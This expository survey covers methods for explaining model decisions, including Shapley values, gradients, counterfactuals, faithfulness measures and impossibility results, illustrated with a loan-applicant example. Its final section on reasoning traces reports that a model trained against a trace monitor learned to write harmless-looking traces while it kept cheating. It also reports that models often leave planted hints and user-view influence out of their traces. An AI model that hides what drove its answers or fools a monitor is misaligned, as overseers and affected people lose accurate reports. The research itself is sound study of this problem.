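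Baseline Shapley also has problems with correlated inputs, because mixing two applicants' values can create an applicant who couldn't exist. Nair and colleagues tested their method on a neural network trained on 50,000 simulated credit-card customers. One refused applicant had a predicted default risk of 29.4%, against a limit of 25%. Her short credit history accounted for about 60% of the gap to the reference, and credit inquiries over the past 12 months for 31%. Card inquiries over 24 months accounted for under 6%, although she differed from the reference even more on that count. The researchers suspected that the overlap between the two counts had distorted the split, so they switched both together, and inquiries as a whole accounted for 36%. However, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes that a large share for a group of credit-card inputs doesn't show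 whether the applicant's balance was too high or her limit too low.

Even with a suitable reference, people can dispute how to divide joint effects. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 to her risk score, though neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley assigns 2 to each of the paired factors, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either paired factor would have lowered her score by 4. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, she would have no reason to check it after reading the notice. Ranking factors by how much correcting each one alone would lower the score doesn't always work either. If either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would be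 listed.

### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. Training a neural network already involves calculating gradients for its weights, and the same procedure, called a backward pass, can calculate them for its inputs. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, calculated input gradients for networks that label photographs. They took the score for one label, such as "dog", calculated its gradient for every pixel, and drew a map in which the pixels with the largest gradients are brightest. Each map takes a single backward pass through the network.

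This method needs more access than the previous two. The user needs the network's weights, or at least an owner willing to return gradients. It also doesn't work on decision trees, because their output changes in jumps. Simonyan and colleagues claim that the map shows which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. They expected these pixels to lie on the object, and used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had never received any information about where the objects were.

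For our applicant, the gradients are +2 for each thousand euros of income, −1 for each percentage point of debt and −10 for each missed payment. The 20-point penalty has a gradient of zero, because at her debt ratio of 40%, a tiny change in debt leaves the penalty in place. The gradients are correct about tiny changes, but they don't include a third of the gap between her and the first reference applicant.

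Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe the same problem with a function that climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1. Their solution, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from a reference r to the actual case x and adds up the gradients on the way:

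IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + α(x − r)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual case. If f has no jumps, the results add up to f(x) − f(r), as Shapley values do. The method needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations, so it is practical for images with thousands of pixels.

The loan formula has a jump, which the lender would first have to replace with a steep ramp. On the line from (30, 30, 0) to our applicant, the number of missed payments rises above zero immediately, while the debt ratio reaches 35% only at the halfway point. Debt therefore triggers the penalty and gets all 20 points. The final scores are −12 for income, −30 for debt and −20 for missed payments, whereas Shapley values rank missed payments first for the same pair of applicants. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar disagreement and call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer.

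For photographs, the usual reference is a black image. Later variants also use a reference, including the one in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), which measures every pixel's contribution against a supposedly uninformative input. It is hard to say what the equivalent of a black image would be for a loan applicant.

### Searching for a change that would have been enough

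Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the weights until the predictions fit. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose doing the reverse. The lender keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's data until the model gives the result she wanted, while changing the data as little as possible:

min over x′, max over λ:  λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

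Here x is the real application, x′ an altered one, y′ the desired output and d the distance between the two applications. The first term is large if the output for x′ is far from y′. The search starts with a small λ and raises it until the output is close enough to y′. Repeating the search from different random starting points can produce several counterfactuals.

The distance formula determines which of them counts as closest. Wachter and colleagues suggest

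d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ (the median absolute deviation) measures how far people's values for input k typically lie from the median. This makes a change cheap if people vary a lot on that input, and it tends to produce answers that change only a few inputs.

They tried the method on a small network with 941 weights that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grades and entrance exam scores. With a cruder distance formula, the search returned a race of 0.3 or −0.4, although the data contained only 0 for white and 1 for black. Once they allowed only those two values and switched to the formula above, the search produced usable sentences, for instance that a student would have had an average prediction with an exam score of 34. For the black students, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions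 depended on race. Race did not appear in the white students' counterfactuals from the same network, so a counterfactual that leaves out an input is no evidence that the model ignores it.

For our applicant, each of these changes would have been enough by itself:

- an income of €40,000, which gives 60 + 80 − 40 − 20 − 20 = 60
- a debt ratio of 28%, which gives 60 + 48 − 28 − 20 = 60
- no missed payments, which gives 60 + 48 − 40 = 68

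Each statement is exactly true of the model, and anyone who can run the model can confirm it by entering the altered application. But the statements don't establish which factor mattered most, because each describes a change that is sufficient to alter the decision when everything else stays the same, and here three different changes are sufficient. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods produce one type of sufficient reason. If the lender calculated Shapley values using each altered application in turn as the reference, the entire gap would go to income the first time, to debt the second and to missed payments the third.

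The size of the changes doesn't settle the matter either, because someone has to decide how many euros are worth one missed payment. Suppose the typical deviations are €10,000 for income, 6 percentage points for debt and one missed payment. Dividing each change by its typical deviation gives distances of 1.6, 2 and 2, so income is the closest. If incomes varied only half as much, the income distance would be 3.2, the largest of the three. The calculation leaves out the applicant's own abilities and difficulties. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, a 2019 paper, lists this among the assumptions such explanations make. Another is that a change in the data corresponds to something a person can do, which fails here because the applicant can't go back and make last year's payments on time.

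A full search would find something better than any of the three. If she reduced her debt ratio to 35% and earned €3,500 more, she would avoid the penalty and reach 60 at a distance of about 1.2. But Wachter and colleagues point out that the smallest change may not be the most helpful, for instance if it involves something the person can't alter, and they suggest giving people several different counterfactuals.

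A search that tries altered applications can work with the model's outputs alone, although the faster version that Wachter and colleagues used also needs gradients. Photographs pose a different problem, because the closest image that gets a different label often looks the same to a human. The search has changed many pixels by amounts too small to see. Researchers use almost the same calculation to fool image classifiers.

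### The case for explaining a finished model

All these methods are practical because they don't require redesigning the model. A bank can keep the model it has built and tested, and apply the same method to its successor. The explanations can also expose faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" and was right 94% of the time on posts held back for testing. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

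Some of these methods are exact within the limits of what they claim. Baseline Shapley divides the whole difference between two given applicants' scores among the model's inputs, if the lender calculates it in full. A counterfactual such as "You would have been approved with a debt ratio of 28%" can be accurate even though it leaves out nearly everything about the model. Running the model once shows whether it is true, however complicated the model is and however the lender found the counterfactual. This is enough to refute the broadest version of the claim that only models designed to be explained can be explained, at least for models with a manageable number of meaningful inputs. Tests and theorems are needed to establish whether the explanations stay reliable on larger models.

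Wachter and colleagues go further and argue that people affected by a decision may not need to understand the model's internal logic. Networks with more than ten million weights were already standard when they wrote, and people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Even if somebody could write a full account of the model, it might be of little use to an applicant. A counterfactual gives her something to act on. Huang and Grote describe it as the standard approach in machine learning for helping people in her position, and add that it takes little computation.

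It also lets the lender keep the model private, which protects its trade secrets and makes the system harder to game. But the lender then decides what to tell the applicant, since it can choose the reference applicant, the distance formula and which of several true counterfactuals to put in the letter. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* calls this power "unchecked". Our applicant might receive a letter that truthfully says she would have needed an income of €40,000, and never learn that paying off some of her debts would have been enough.

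## How far after-the-fact explanations can be trusted

The lender's explanations are easy to check against the formula because it has only three inputs, but nobody can do the same for a photo-labelling network with millions of weights. The explanation for such a network is usually a picture that looks sensible, so researchers have had to find indirect ways to test whether it depends on the network at all.

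### Maps from scrambled networks

If a network correctly labels a photograph of a junco and an explanation method highlights the bird, the highlighting alone doesn't show that the network relied on the bird. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, would also outline it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some popular methods produced pictures strikingly similar to an edge detector's, and introduced two tests of how much each method depends on the network.

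One test destroys what a trained network has learned, one layer at a time. The researchers replaced the weights in the top layer with random numbers, then did the same to each layer below until nothing remained of the training. After each step, they recalculated the map for the same image and compared it with the original map. The largest network, which sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, took 17 steps. The others were small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

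Plain gradient maps changed when the researchers scrambled the network, as they should. GradCAM, which draws a coarse heat map from the gradients at a late layer, also produced different maps. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map however much of the network they scrambled. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together, did too.

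With integrated gradients, the bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the signs of the values had become meaningless. When the researchers took signs into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. A viewer would easily miss this because the photograph itself remains visible in the map. The method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and a reference image, so if the reference is black, bright pixels tend to get large values whatever the gradients are.

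For the other test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images and trained new networks until the networks had memorised over 95% of the wrong labels. On new images these networks did no better than chance. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten 0 as evidence for the answer. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could also mistake an integrated-gradients map from such a network for a legitimate one.

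Failing these tests rules a method out for any task that depends on what the network learned. A method that passes can still produce maps that change with the weights but misrepresent them. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies an existing method to pass, so that the outline of a handwritten 3 disappears when the network has learned from randomised data. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to a newly designed image model and reports that the model's maps change a lot.

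### Different methods, different reasons

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which inputs came top, in what order and with what sign. They didn't mind differences in the numbers themselves, which nearly all of them thought weren't comparable between methods. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal disagree about whether a bankruptcy counted towards it or against it.

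The researchers then measured disagreement among six methods: LIME, a sampling version of Shapley values, integrated gradients and three simpler gradient methods. They tested a neural network trained on seven facts about each of 4,937 American defendants. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to put the inputs in opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger for data on 1,000 German loan applicants, with twenty inputs each. It was stronger still for sentences from news articles, where most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words.

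For photographs, how well the methods agreed depended on whether they ranked patches of the image or single pixels. LIME and Shapley values both ranked patches, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical orders. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, ranked single pixels, and the correlation between their rankings was 0.001.

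Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to about 25 people, roughly half from academia and half from industry. In 68% of the responses, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When the researchers asked which one they would rely on, participants gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know in 86% of the responses.

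Disagreement between methods doesn't show that any of them is wrong. Shapley values and integrated gradients gave our loan applicant different main reasons, and both calculations were correct. But she would read either list as the reasons for her refusal. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) surveys earlier work and reports that an operator can exploit the choice of methods, or develop the model and its explanations together, so that the explanations always look innocuous.

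*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more. Data scientists would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods that agree can still make the same mistake.

### Three measures of faithfulness

It would be better to measure which of two conflicting explanations is more faithful, but the measures conflict too. Shanklin and colleagues compare eight of them, and three are enough to show the problem. Let s(x) be the model's score for the decision being explained. For a refused applicant, a higher score then means a stronger case for refusal.

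Infidelity tests the numbers in a feature attribution. If φᵢ is the number for input i, and a tester subtracts an amount Iᵢ from each input, the attribution predicts that the score will fall by Σ φᵢIᵢ. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction over many such changes:

INFD = E[ (Σ φᵢIᵢ − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² ]

The other two measures test a list R of named inputs. For sufficiency, the tester keeps the named inputs and removes the rest, for instance by setting them to reference values. A small drop in the score means that the named inputs are nearly enough to produce it:

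SUFF = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

For comprehensiveness, the tester removes the named inputs and keeps the rest. A large drop means that the score depended on them:

COMP = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Shanklin and colleagues construct a numerical example with four inputs, which we can call income, debts, missed payments and credit history. The applicant's refusal score is 20. Setting one input at a time to its reference value lowers the score by 12 for income, 3 for debts, 2 for missed payments and 1 for credit history. If only two inputs keep the applicant's values, the score is 7 for debts and missed payments, 6 for missed payments and credit history, 5 for income and credit history, and 1 for income and debts. The example compares three explanations, each of which selects the two inputs to which it assigns the highest numbers. Infidelity here covers changes to one input at a time.

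| | Numbers, in the order above | Inputs named | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | Income, debts | 0 | 20 − 1 = 19 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | Debts, missed payments | 25.5 | 20 − 7 = 13 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | Missed payments, history | 28 | 20 − 6 = 14 | 20 − 1 = 19 |

B is more faithful than C when measured by sufficiency, but less faithful when measured by comprehensiveness. A has a perfect infidelity score but comes last on the other two measures. The model is fairly ordinary, in that restoring any of the applicant's values never lowers the refusal score.

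The measures conflict because they test different claims. "Debts and missed payments" could mean that these two factors were enough for the refusal, or that the refusal depended on them. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness requires an explanation's claim about the model to be accurate, but doesn't specify what the claim is. More careful measurement won't settle which claim is meant. They recommend choosing a measure based on the explanation's purpose, and publishing the choice and the reasons for it. An applicant looking for errors in her file needs to know what the refusal depended on, which is closer to what comprehensiveness measures. If she wants to know whether the named factors alone would have been enough for a refusal, sufficiency is closer.

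This is sensible, but the lender should have to choose before it sees the results. Otherwise it could pick whichever measure flatters its explanations.

All eight measures are also limited because they use only the model's scores for the original and altered applications. Two models that agree on the score for every possible application would get the same marks, even if they calculated the scores in completely different ways. And the altered applications may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's scores for them may not mean much.

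### Correct shares, wrong conclusions

Even if an explanation attributes a 12-point loss to an applicant's income, earning more would not necessarily raise her score, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. An applicant who reads such an explanation will probably conclude that it would.

Two hypothetical lenders score people on income alone. Both give our applicant, who earns €24,000, a score of 48 and the reference applicant, who earns €30,000, a score of 60, so income accounts for −12 points at both. The first lender adds 2 points for every extra thousand euros. The second subtracts 2 points for every extra thousand up to €26,000 and adds 4 points for every extra thousand above that. If our applicant earns another €1,000, her score rises to 50 at the first lender and falls to 46 at the second.

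A method is "complete" if its numbers add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score, so any complete method has to give the same number in both cases. The theorems concern complete methods that are also "linear", such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. If a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, a linear method gives each input the number it would get if its part of the model stood alone, so the example extends to models with several inputs.

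Bilodeau and colleagues need two assumptions for the general result:

1. The input can vary on both sides of the applicant's value, and at least some of the reference data lie outside the range she is asking about.
2. The possible models include ones that behave in any of the ways she is considering inside that range and follow simple bent lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

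Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution number, some possible model has both. It follows that no rule for interpreting the number can be reliable. Take a rule that answers yes or no to "would earning more help?". Its sensitivity is the lowest probability that it answers yes among all the possible models for which the true answer is yes, and its specificity is the lowest probability that it answers no among those for which the true answer is no. The theorem states that

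specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the explanation and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which is as good as the limit allows.

This is a worst-case result, and actual training might rarely produce anything like the second lender's model. So Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and tried to infer from the attributions whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, though nobody could have known in advance which ones. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

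The theorem still allows some reliable answers. All these methods describe linear models correctly, and gradients correctly predict the effects of sufficiently small changes. Anyone who can run the model can also test directly how changing an input affects the output. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels of an X-ray where a watermark might appear. If there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases where a 5% change in those pixels moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. Our applicant needs only one run to find out how another €1,000 would affect the output.

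The lender can therefore avoid the problem by claiming less. "Your income accounts for 12 points of the gap between you and the reference applicant" is true at both lenders. The lender has to test separately whether earning more would raise the applicant's score.

A lender calculates exact Shapley values and counterfactuals from its own model's scores, and anyone with access to the model can prove the lender wrong if it makes a mistake. This weakens the argument in Leonelli's *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) that people can't use after-the-fact explanations to contest a decision because the explanations have "no formal relationship" to the reasoning behind it. The argument is fair against LIME, whose simple model is not the one that made the decision. Leonelli is also right that neither Shapley values nor counterfactuals describe the steps by which the model reached the score.

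### What the applicant can rule out

Günther and colleagues ask what an explanation adds to a person's knowledge of the model's other outputs. Their framework starts from the set of models she considers possible. Learning the output for her own case leaves a smaller set, F_predict, and the explanation may reduce it further to F_explain. Now draw a random sample S of other cases. The explanation is "informative" if, for large enough samples, there is some chance that it rules out a pattern of outputs on S:

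P( F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ) > 0

Whether it does so depends on what she already knows about the model.

| Explanation | Uninformative if she knows only that the model is | Informative if she knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | a smooth function, even one of limited steepness | the steepness and the rate at which it changes have known limits |
| Shapley values averaged over the data | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
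| Rule with some exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Rule with no exceptions | – | the model is a decision tree of any depth |
| Some counterfactual | a decision tree of any depth, or a continuous function | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| The closest counterfactual | – | the model is a decision tree of any depth, or a continuous function |

The negative results all have similar proofs. For any model that fits the applicant's own output and any finite sample of other cases, a rich enough set of possible models contains another model that gives the same outputs on the whole sample and produces the explanation she received. This second model differs from the first only in regions too small to contain any of the sampled cases. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, since the same construction works for any finite number of them.

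Suppose our applicant is correctly told that a debt ratio of 28% would have been enough. If she knows only that the lender uses a neural network, she can't rule out that it would refuse her at 27%. If the lender also guaranteed that lower debts never reduce a score, she would know that any lower ratio would also be enough, as long as nothing else changes. Günther and colleagues recommend adding information of this kind to explanations.

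The paper's original title, *Informative Post-hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, was broader than the theorems in its current version. The closest counterfactual is informative even for very complicated models, because every application closer to the applicant's than the counterfactual must get the same decision she did. The trees in the table need not be simple either, since a limit of a thousand levels would be enough if the applicant knows the limit.

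An explanation can be faithful without being informative. If a model adds up one curve per input, Shapley values recover each input's contribution exactly, but they are uninformative if the curves may be arbitrarily jagged. Günther and colleagues still recommend such explanations for exploring data and finding bugs. Their definition of informativeness requires certainty. An applicant who thinks jagged models are unlikely but not impossible might still learn something from the explanation, and they leave that case to future research.

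Retraining a model can also change its explanations. If two inputs are correlated, equally good models may rank them in opposite orders, as with the annual and monthly incomes in the earlier scorecard. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, in a short, computer-checked argument, that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and also order every pair of inputs. An applicant might be refused in May mainly for her debts and, after retraining, in June mainly for her missed payments, though her file is the same and each letter is faithful to the model in use at the time. The lender could avoid this by not ranking correlated inputs against each other.

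### The cost of exact reasons

Günther and colleagues' negative results do not apply to the closest counterfactual or the rule with no exceptions, so it matters whether a lender can find them. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) study models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no. For these models, the minimum change is the smallest number of inputs that must flip to reverse the decision. A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other inputs are.

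The small scorecard at the beginning approved anyone with 30 points. The applicant would have got her loan if she hadn't missed a payment, so the minimum change is one input. The missed payment is also a sufficient reason for refusing her, because nobody with one can score more than 10.

Checking a sufficient reason is just as easy for larger linear models. The lender gives every unlisted input its most favourable value and adds up the points. In a neural network, the best value for one input may depend on all the others, so this shortcut fails. Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 30 yes-or-no inputs have about a billion combinations.

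| Task | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the minimum change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Check a given sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

"Polynomial" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. No algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem that quickly unless P = NP, which is an open question. Computer scientists believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are even harder.

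These results support the common view that trees and linear models are easier to explain than neural networks, but they don't settle which of the two is easier. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard for trees and easy for linear models. Counting the ways to complete a half-finished application that would lead to approval is easy for trees, but as hard for linear models as for neural networks. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) finds that statements such as "we would have refused you even if you had kept the same job for five years" are easier to find for both than for neural networks. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability. A computer can quickly find the minimum change for a tree far too big for a person to read.

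The hardness results describe the worst cases as models grow, so exact answers may still be practical for a small network. For trees, the fast algorithms from Izza and colleagues give an exact reason with no unnecessary facts in it. A different reason might be shorter, but finding the shortest is the NP-complete problem in the table. A lender with a scorecard or a tree can therefore prove to an applicant that it would refuse anyone with these two facts in their file. A lender with a large neural network can easily confirm that a particular change would have been enough, but it may never be able to prove that a smaller one would not have been.

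## Reasoning traces written before the answer

A lender could also paste the application into a language model and have it reason step by step before deciding. Because the model writes this text, called a reasoning trace, before it decides, the trace can contribute to the decision, unlike a Shapley value or a counterfactual.

### How the text becomes part of the calculation

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time. It runs all the text so far through its layers, gets a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one and adds it to the text. Then it does the same again with the longer text. If x is the prompt, c the trace and y the answer, the model M draws first the trace and then the answer:

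c ~ M( · | x)

y ~ M( · | x, c)

The answer can depend on the trace, but it can also depend directly on the prompt, which remains part of the input throughout.

*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang et al., 2026) surveys research on what traces do for a model. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of calculations in a row before it produces a word. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, this prevents it from solving problems that need more successive steps as they grow, such as checking whether two points in a large network are connected. With a trace, the model can write down an intermediate result and use it as input on the next pass, so a longer trace allows more successive steps. Researchers have found components that do this, for instance by looking up "Step 4" to write "Step 5".

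Suppose the lender gives a language model the original scorecard formula, and the model writes "60 plus 48 is 108, less 40 is 68, less 20 is 48, which is under 60, so refuse". When it gets to the last subtraction, it can take the 68 from its own text. But the application is still part of the input, so the layers may instead arrive at "refuse" by another route, such as the applicant's resemblance to people who were poor risks in the training data. Pan and colleagues describe a study of one model that worked out answers directly from the question while also following the written steps.

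Sometimes the words in a reasoning trace make no difference to the answer. After suitable training, some models could solve problems they had previously failed if they first wrote rows of dots, because every extra dot gives the network another pass through its layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that the dots help only when the network can work out the parts of a problem in parallel, not when each step needs the result of the one before.

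### What training rewards

LIME produces its explanation after the model has made its decision, so deleting the explanation doesn't change the decision. Deleting a reasoning trace before the model answers, however, changes the answer on some questions. The trace passes Gao and colleagues' test for a built-in explanation only on those questions.

Unlike a Shapley value, a trace has no definition that fixes what it must contain. Developers have a model write many traces for questions with known answers, and an algorithm makes the traces that led to correct answers more likely. It adjusts the model to

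maximise E[ r(y) ]

where the reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward depends on the answer y but not on what the trace c contains. Training therefore favours any text that helps the model get the answer right, and does nothing to favour text that lists everything else that affected the answer. The trace is a by-product of training for correct answers, and nobody designed it to be a complete record.

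Developers could reward the traces as well, but this can backfire. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model's reward depended partly on a monitor that read its traces. The model learned to write harmless-looking traces and kept cheating at its tasks.

### Four requirements for a faithful trace

Barez and colleagues set four requirements for a trace to count as a faithful explanation. They use an example with an easily checked answer, finding the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical trace finds the third side with Pythagoras's theorem, √(25 + 144) = 13, and then adds the three sides, 5 + 12 + 13 = 30.

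1. Causal relevance: every step has to matter to the answer. A tester could change the first step to "the third side is 16" and let the model continue. If it still answers 30, the written step made no difference. Models sometimes do this without any tester, calculating 16 in one line and using 13 in a later one without comment.
2. Causal dependence: the answer has to come from the reasoning. Suppose the prompt also contains the false statement that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. The model works through Pythagoras, copies the 32 into its last line and gives that as its answer. Its steps about the third side are correct, but they didn't produce the 32.
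3. Completeness: the trace has to disclose every critical cause. This one leaves out the false statement in the prompt. It doesn't need to describe every multiplication in the network.
4. Soundness: the steps have to follow the rules of good reasoning, and 5 + 12 + 13 = 32 doesn't.

Soundness is an odd requirement for an explanation. Barez and colleagues concede that it isn't strictly necessary, since a model's actual reasoning may be bad, but then call all four requirements "jointly necessary". A trace that correctly reports a mistake is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense and is probably the most useful kind for a refused applicant. If the model added up her points wrongly and the trace shows the wrong sum, she can cite that line to contest the refusal.

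Many researchers assume that the other three requirements are met. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that involve reasoning traces. About 22% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that a trace shows how a model reached its answer.

### Planted hints

To test completeness, researchers usually ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The hint presumably caused the switch, so a complete trace should mention it.

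Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they ordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. Their traces gave reasons for the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

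Developers have since trained models to write long traces before answering. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed a hint, it mentioned the hint about 25% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 models that anyone can download. He planted the same six kinds of hint in 498 questions and got 10,276 answers that had switched to the hinted option. Overall, 69.7% of the traces acknowledged the hint, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly better. The wording of the hint mattered a great deal:

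| What the hint suggests about the answer | Traces that acknowledge it |
|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is correct | 53.9% |
| Data tags in the question mark it as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone got it by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

(The sixth hint, which only reordered the options, rarely changed an answer.)

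DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, nearly twice its earlier rate. Young suggests three possible reasons for the difference: his hints were more explicit, the online version of the model may have changed, and his criterion for acknowledging a hint was broader. Scoring the same traces differently raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. These percentages depend on the test as well as the model, so a lender shouldn't read 74.8% as the chance that a trace is complete.

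Young also searched the traces and final answers for words that referred to the hint. He found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A lender that sent the applicant only the final answer would often withhold the text that mentions what really influenced the decision.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a much lower rate of 20.7% for 11 models, including 2% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this rate covers all 1,908 ordinary trials, including those in which the model ignored the hint, where a trace that doesn't mention the hint leaves out no cause of the answer. Mehta also used keywords to identify mentions of hints, without checking the results by hand. Telling the models to look out for hints raised the rate to 100%, but models given this instruction also reported a hint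 68% of the time when the questions contained none. In a further test, the instruction reduced their accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7%.

Most things that might influence a decision are harder to spot than a sentence that gives away the answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested subtler cues on 15 newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, about a county-board vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model also receives information about the user's political views. It gets either a plain summary of those views or raw material, such as emails, from which it has to infer them. This information appears either in the user's message or in the result of a software tool's lookup.

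The researchers kept only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue. They then measured how often its answer followed the user's views without any statement in the trace that it was tailoring the answer:

unrecorded influence = F × (1 − V)

In all 15 models, when answers followed the cue, their traces stated the decision to follow it less often for raw material than for summaries, and less often for tool results than for messages. The difference between messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

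This is a bad sign for lenders, because their software would normally use a tool to fetch an applicant's file, which would be mostly raw material. Gema and colleagues' standard is demanding, because a trace that mentions the user's views without stating an intention to follow them doesn't count. But an applicant would want to know whether something in her file affected the decision, and she couldn't learn that from a bare mention.

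Even a model that mentioned every planted hint might leave out causes that no researcher had planted, such as her postcode.

### Which steps changed the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, test the individual steps of a trace. They cut the trace off after each step, let the model finish it 50 times from there, and count how often it reaches its original answer. The importance of a step is the change in that probability:

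A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the probability that the model reaches its original answer from the text so far, s, and Q(s, a) is that probability after the model adds step a. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they can be confident that it changes the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

One trace for a geometry problem contains two remarks that the model may have made an error. The first is about the setup of the problem, and the probability doesn't change. The second is about the coordinates of point A, and the probability jumps from about 52% to 94%. A reader would have no obvious way to tell which remark mattered.

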